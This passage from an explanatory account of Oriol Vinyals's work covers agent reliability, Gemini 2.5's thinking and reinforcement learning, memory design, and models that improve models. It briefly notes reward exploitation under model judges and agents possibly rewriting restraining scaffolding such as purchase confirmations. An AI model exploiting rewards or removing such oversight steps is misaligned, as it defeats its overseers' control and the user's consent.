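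Long tasks are harder, partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right but cannot recover from a mistake would finish a 6-step task 94 percent of the time and a 200-step task only 13 percent of the time. To finish half of the 200-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.65 percent of its steps right.

In July 2026 the best model fully completed 20.6 percent of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, according to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). Steelman Labs calls agents unreliable, slow and expensive, and argues that most earlier tests overstated their ability by using static pages and clean text. It includes WebVoyager among these tests, although WebVoyager uses real websites. It also criticises agents for using a great deal of computation to work around the graphical interface. Vinyals might have objected less to this, since the body he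 had in mind for agents included running code.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 were much higher by late August. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported 73 percent for Sai, an agent from Simular, and 62.57 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, because the July figure excludes credit for partly finished tasks and the August figures may include it.

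## Gemini 2.5, thinking models and his later views on memory

In his December 2024 interview with Fry, Vinyals said he hoped that giving a model more time to work on an answer would get around some of the limits of pre-training. Google released an experimental model of this kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the same month. In March 2025 it announced Gemini 2.5, which had thinking built in. Vinyals said little in public about how 2.5 worked. The main account is Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), which gives the views of the whole project and not his in particular.

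### How a thinking model works

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, and each run, called a forward pass, does a limited amount of computation. Earlier Gemini models began their answers immediately, so the first token of an answer to a hard problem got little more computation than the first token of a greeting. A thinking model first writes out intermediate reasoning, which goes into its context so that it can use it when writing the answer. To multiply 47 by 68, for example, it might write that 47 × 70 is 3,290 and then subtract 94 to get 3,196, because each of these steps is easier than producing the result in one go.

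The Gemini 2.5 models can run tens of thousands of forward passes before they respond. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it runs about 68 times as many passes as it would for the answer alone.

Models learn to use this extra time through reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Google has not published its algorithm, but a common method works as follows. Suppose the answer to a competition problem is 204. The model attempts the problem eight times and gets 204 twice. A program gives the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

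Nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to copy. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result, become more common. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. The model also gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it reasoned soundly or guessed.

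The Gemini team used more computation for reinforcement learning in 2.5 than before and emphasised "verifiable rewards", which are based on answers that can be checked. Vinyals had told Fry that poems lack such a clean reward. But the team also used models to judge outputs, which leaves room for the kind of exploitation he had warned her about.

Gemini 2.5 adjusts its thinking time to each request. A developer can also set a thinking budget, which caps the number of reasoning tokens, to save time and money.

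### What thinking added

The team tested the effect by giving the same model different thinking budgets. It used AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for school students), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The model was significantly more accurate with larger budgets.

Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, the score on LiveCodeBench rose from 30.5 to 74.2 percent, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, rose from 34.2 to 67.2 percent. These gains are weaker evidence that thinking helps, because Google also changed the architecture, the training data and much else, and the team reports a "considerable boost" from pre-training alone. Thinking helped less on very long inputs, adding only about four points to 2.5 Flash's MRCR score at a million tokens.

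### Gemini plays Pokémon

A long game tests whether a model can keep planning over thousands of steps. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the Game Boy game *Pokémon Blue* and streamed its progress online. His software gave the model screenshots and information from the game's memory, and turned its replies into button presses. Separate instances of Gemini helped plan routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles.

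Gemini finished the game in 813 hours. It finished a second run in 406.5 hours after Zhang improved the software, so the result reflects his work as well as the model's ability.

According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the model's window, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. An agent comparing hotels at 5,000 tokens a step would reach 100,000 tokens after 20 steps. The team called the observation anecdotal, and it comes from one game and one set of software. Still, it suggests that a model may be able to find a fact in a long context and still plan poorly with it.

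The agent's written notes also caused trouble, because false information about the game sometimes got into its goals and summaries and could take a very long time to correct. For example, Gemini spent many hours in *Pokémon Blue* looking for tea that the player must bring to a guard in a later remake, but which does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*.

### Whether progress was slowing

On 13 December 2024, the day after Google DeepMind released Vinyals's conversation with Fry, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will end". He argued that computing power was growing but that there was only one internet to train on. He was accepting an award for the 2014 translation paper he had written with Vinyals and Quoc Le.

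Vinyals answered this view in November 2025, when Google launched Gemini 3. He wrote on X that the team had achieved a "drastic jump" in pre-training, contrary to the popular belief that scaling was over. He said the difference between Gemini 2.5 and 3 was as big as any they had seen, with "no walls in sight". He called post-training "a total greenfield", with plenty of room for better algorithms.

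This launch-day post about his own product was much more optimistic than his warning to Fry, eleven months earlier, about diminishing returns from larger models. The two statements are compatible if most of the jump came from better methods, which he had also told Fry would matter more. In the May 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, one of the four Gemini leads said that current models were not much bigger than those of three or four years earlier, which supports this reading. But Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 or 3, or the computation used to train them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

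### Learning new rules

Vinyals discussed what he wanted from post-training on Jacob Effron's podcast, Unsupervised Learning, in May 2026, the day after Google's annual I/O conference. According to the podcast's summary, he said that language models are short of data in a way that game-playing systems never were. AlphaZero could always play another game against itself and find out who had won, whereas language models have no endless supply of varied tasks with reliable scores. Vinyals did find that training on narrow subjects such as mathematics and code improved models surprisingly well in other areas.

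According to 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Vinyals cared most about whether a model could learn new rules, adapt to a new environment and get better with experience. He did not think the goal should be a champion mathematician or programmer. An invented card game would test this ability better than another mathematics exam, because the model could not have practised it in training. His old hope of teaching a model StarCraft by talking to it required the same ability.

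He also said that many people would have called today's models AGI if they had seen them seven years earlier. He had told Fry something similar in 2024. But according to 凤凰网科技, the models still lacked continual learning from real experience, a gap he had also pointed out in 2022.

### Models that write their own scaffolding

Scaffolding, such as Zhang's program for Pokémon, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Vinyals told Effron that Google first makes the model very good, then builds a system around it, and finally improves the two together as far as possible. He expected models to eventually write the scaffolding themselves, including sub-agents for parts of a task.

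This came up on the podcast alongside the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Hand-written scaffolding contains a lot of such knowledge. If a developer specifies that one agent searches, another writes and a third checks, the arrangement may suit some tasks and waste effort on others. Vinyals wanted the model to fit the process to the task, deciding "should you reason, for how long should you reason" (quoted in AI Builders Brief, 2026).

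However, some scaffolding is meant to restrain the model. For example, Project Mariner asked the user to confirm a purchase, and a developer would presumably not want the agent to rewrite that step.

### Context, files or weights

In 2022 Vinyals had left open whether teaching a model something should change its weights. By 2026, according to AI Builders Brief, he considered working memory (the context) already strong and thought models still lacked lasting knowledge that they could look up. He favoured keeping that knowledge in a personal knowledge base of files and folders over training separate weights for each user.

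Suppose that Marta, the user from Sabadell, has an agent book all her travel, and that their past sessions add up to 5 million tokens. That is five times what a million-token window holds, and a window large enough to keep everything in context would make each request slow and expensive. In a talk published by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, the researcher Jack Morris gave output speeds of 10,000 tokens per second with a short context and 130 with a long one.

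With files, the agent would write notes after each trip, such as that Marta is allergic to feathers or that a certain hotel adds a cleaning fee. Before the next booking, it would search the notes and load only the relevant ones, perhaps 2,000 tokens. Marta could read, correct or delete them. The notes would still work if Google replaced the model.

However, the agent would have to find the right note, and the note would have to be true. At a 2026 AI Engineer conference, a speaker named Khemani described a memory ChatGPT had saved about an upcoming trip to Bengaluru. Khemani was in San Francisco by then, but the old plan still went into the context of new conversations. The user could delete the entry, but ChatGPT had not recognised that it was out of date. The search for tea in *Pokémon Blue* shows how much time an agent can lose to a false belief that stays in its notes.

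Google could instead train a version of the model on Marta's sessions. That version would not need to search, and it might learn habits of hers that are hard to describe in a note, such as how she weighs price against comfort. But the training could damage other abilities, and removing a single fact later would be difficult.

Vinyals's main objection was the cost of serving such models. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each would take up 200 gigabytes. To produce the next token, the chips must read weights from memory. If 50 users share the weights, the chips can read them once and compute a token for each user. Fifty personal versions would take up 10 terabytes, and the chips would have to read each one separately. Engineers can greatly reduce the memory and reading required by training only a small set of additional weights for each user, but Marta's notes might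 still be smaller, at less than a megabyte.

This argument concerns cost and does not show that models learn better from files. It is also weaker when many people share the same knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of the start-up Engram, want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it knows the company as a long-serving employee does. A company with a thousand employees could then spread the cost of one custom model across all of them.

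The Gemini leads also discussed memory in May 2026, in the conversation between Vinyals, Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technologist. One of them looked forward to a model that could improve from its interactions through "some sort of knowledge base update", without necessarily updating its weights. The speaker said that examples of this already worked, but not well enough for everyone to want the feature switched on. The published transcript and a summary in the newsletter The Neuron differ on who made the predictions, so the remark may not be Vinyals's, although it closely matches what he told Effron. Another participant complained that models brought up irrelevant personal details, such as a friend's birthday party.

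### Models that improve models

In the same conversation, one speaker, though it is again uncertain who, predicted that by Google's I/O conference in 2027, models and agents would be generating significant components of Gemini under the guidance of researchers. In his interview with Vinyals, Effron suggested that other laboratories were more focused on code and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while Google concentrated on models of the physical world. Vinyals replied that these were different matters, because a model that improves itself could work with video as well as text. He said that models could reprogram and improve themselves, and that he was actively working on this.

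Neither the podcast's summary nor AI Builders Brief mentions any risk he saw in self-improvement, though such short accounts could easily have omitted one. He had raised safety with Fry in 2024, when he urged developers to sandbox agents' tools. Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities in areas including weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deception. It found significant increases in some, but none reached a Critical Capability Level, the point at which Google's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

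Vinyals left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with Dean, Quoc Le and veteran Google engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. Google was a founding investor, according to iSabadell.cat's *El sabadellenc Oriol Vinyals i tres cervells més de l'IA de Google* (2026). Dean became chief executive. In *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*, Jacobs and Dean describe it as a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter includes a social purpose) that aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering.

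On its website, Discovery Loop describes research as a cycle in which people propose an experiment, run it, examine the results and try again. The company wants AI systems to carry out the whole cycle, with thousands of experiments running at once. It is starting with machine learning research and plans to use the results to improve its own technology before moving on to fields such as medicine and solar energy. It believes the approach can work for any problem in science and engineering "with measurable outcomes". Vinyals had told Fry that he expected superintelligence first on problems of this kind.

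Dean reported in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that by 2 December the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion. Its agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure, but Dean did not say how many loops had produced an improvement. He also put the team's productivity per person at at least ten times what it had seen elsewhere, without naming the metrics. Neither his post nor the company's website discusses the risks of automating AI research.
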